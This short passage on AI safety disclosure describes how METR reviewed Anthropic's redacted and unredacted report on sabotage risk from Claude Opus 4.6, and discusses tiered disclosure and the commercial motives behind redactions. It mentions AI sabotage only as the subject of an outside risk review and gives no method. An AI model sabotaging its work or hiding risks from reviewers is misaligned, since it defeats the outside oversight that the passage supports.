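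A disclosure is hard to judge when the details a company withholds are themselves the evidence. In that case, an outsider can read them on the public's behalf and judge whether the company was right to withhold them. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed both the argument and the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for them. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR has also suggested giving different levels of detail to governments, outside researchers and trusted intermediaries. The summary mentions the drawback that a developer obliged to share the risks it finds may prefer not to look for them.

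Companies also withhold evidence for reasons unrelated to attackers. Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may reflect a sincere safety concern, since faster competitors could build more dangerous models sooner, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business.
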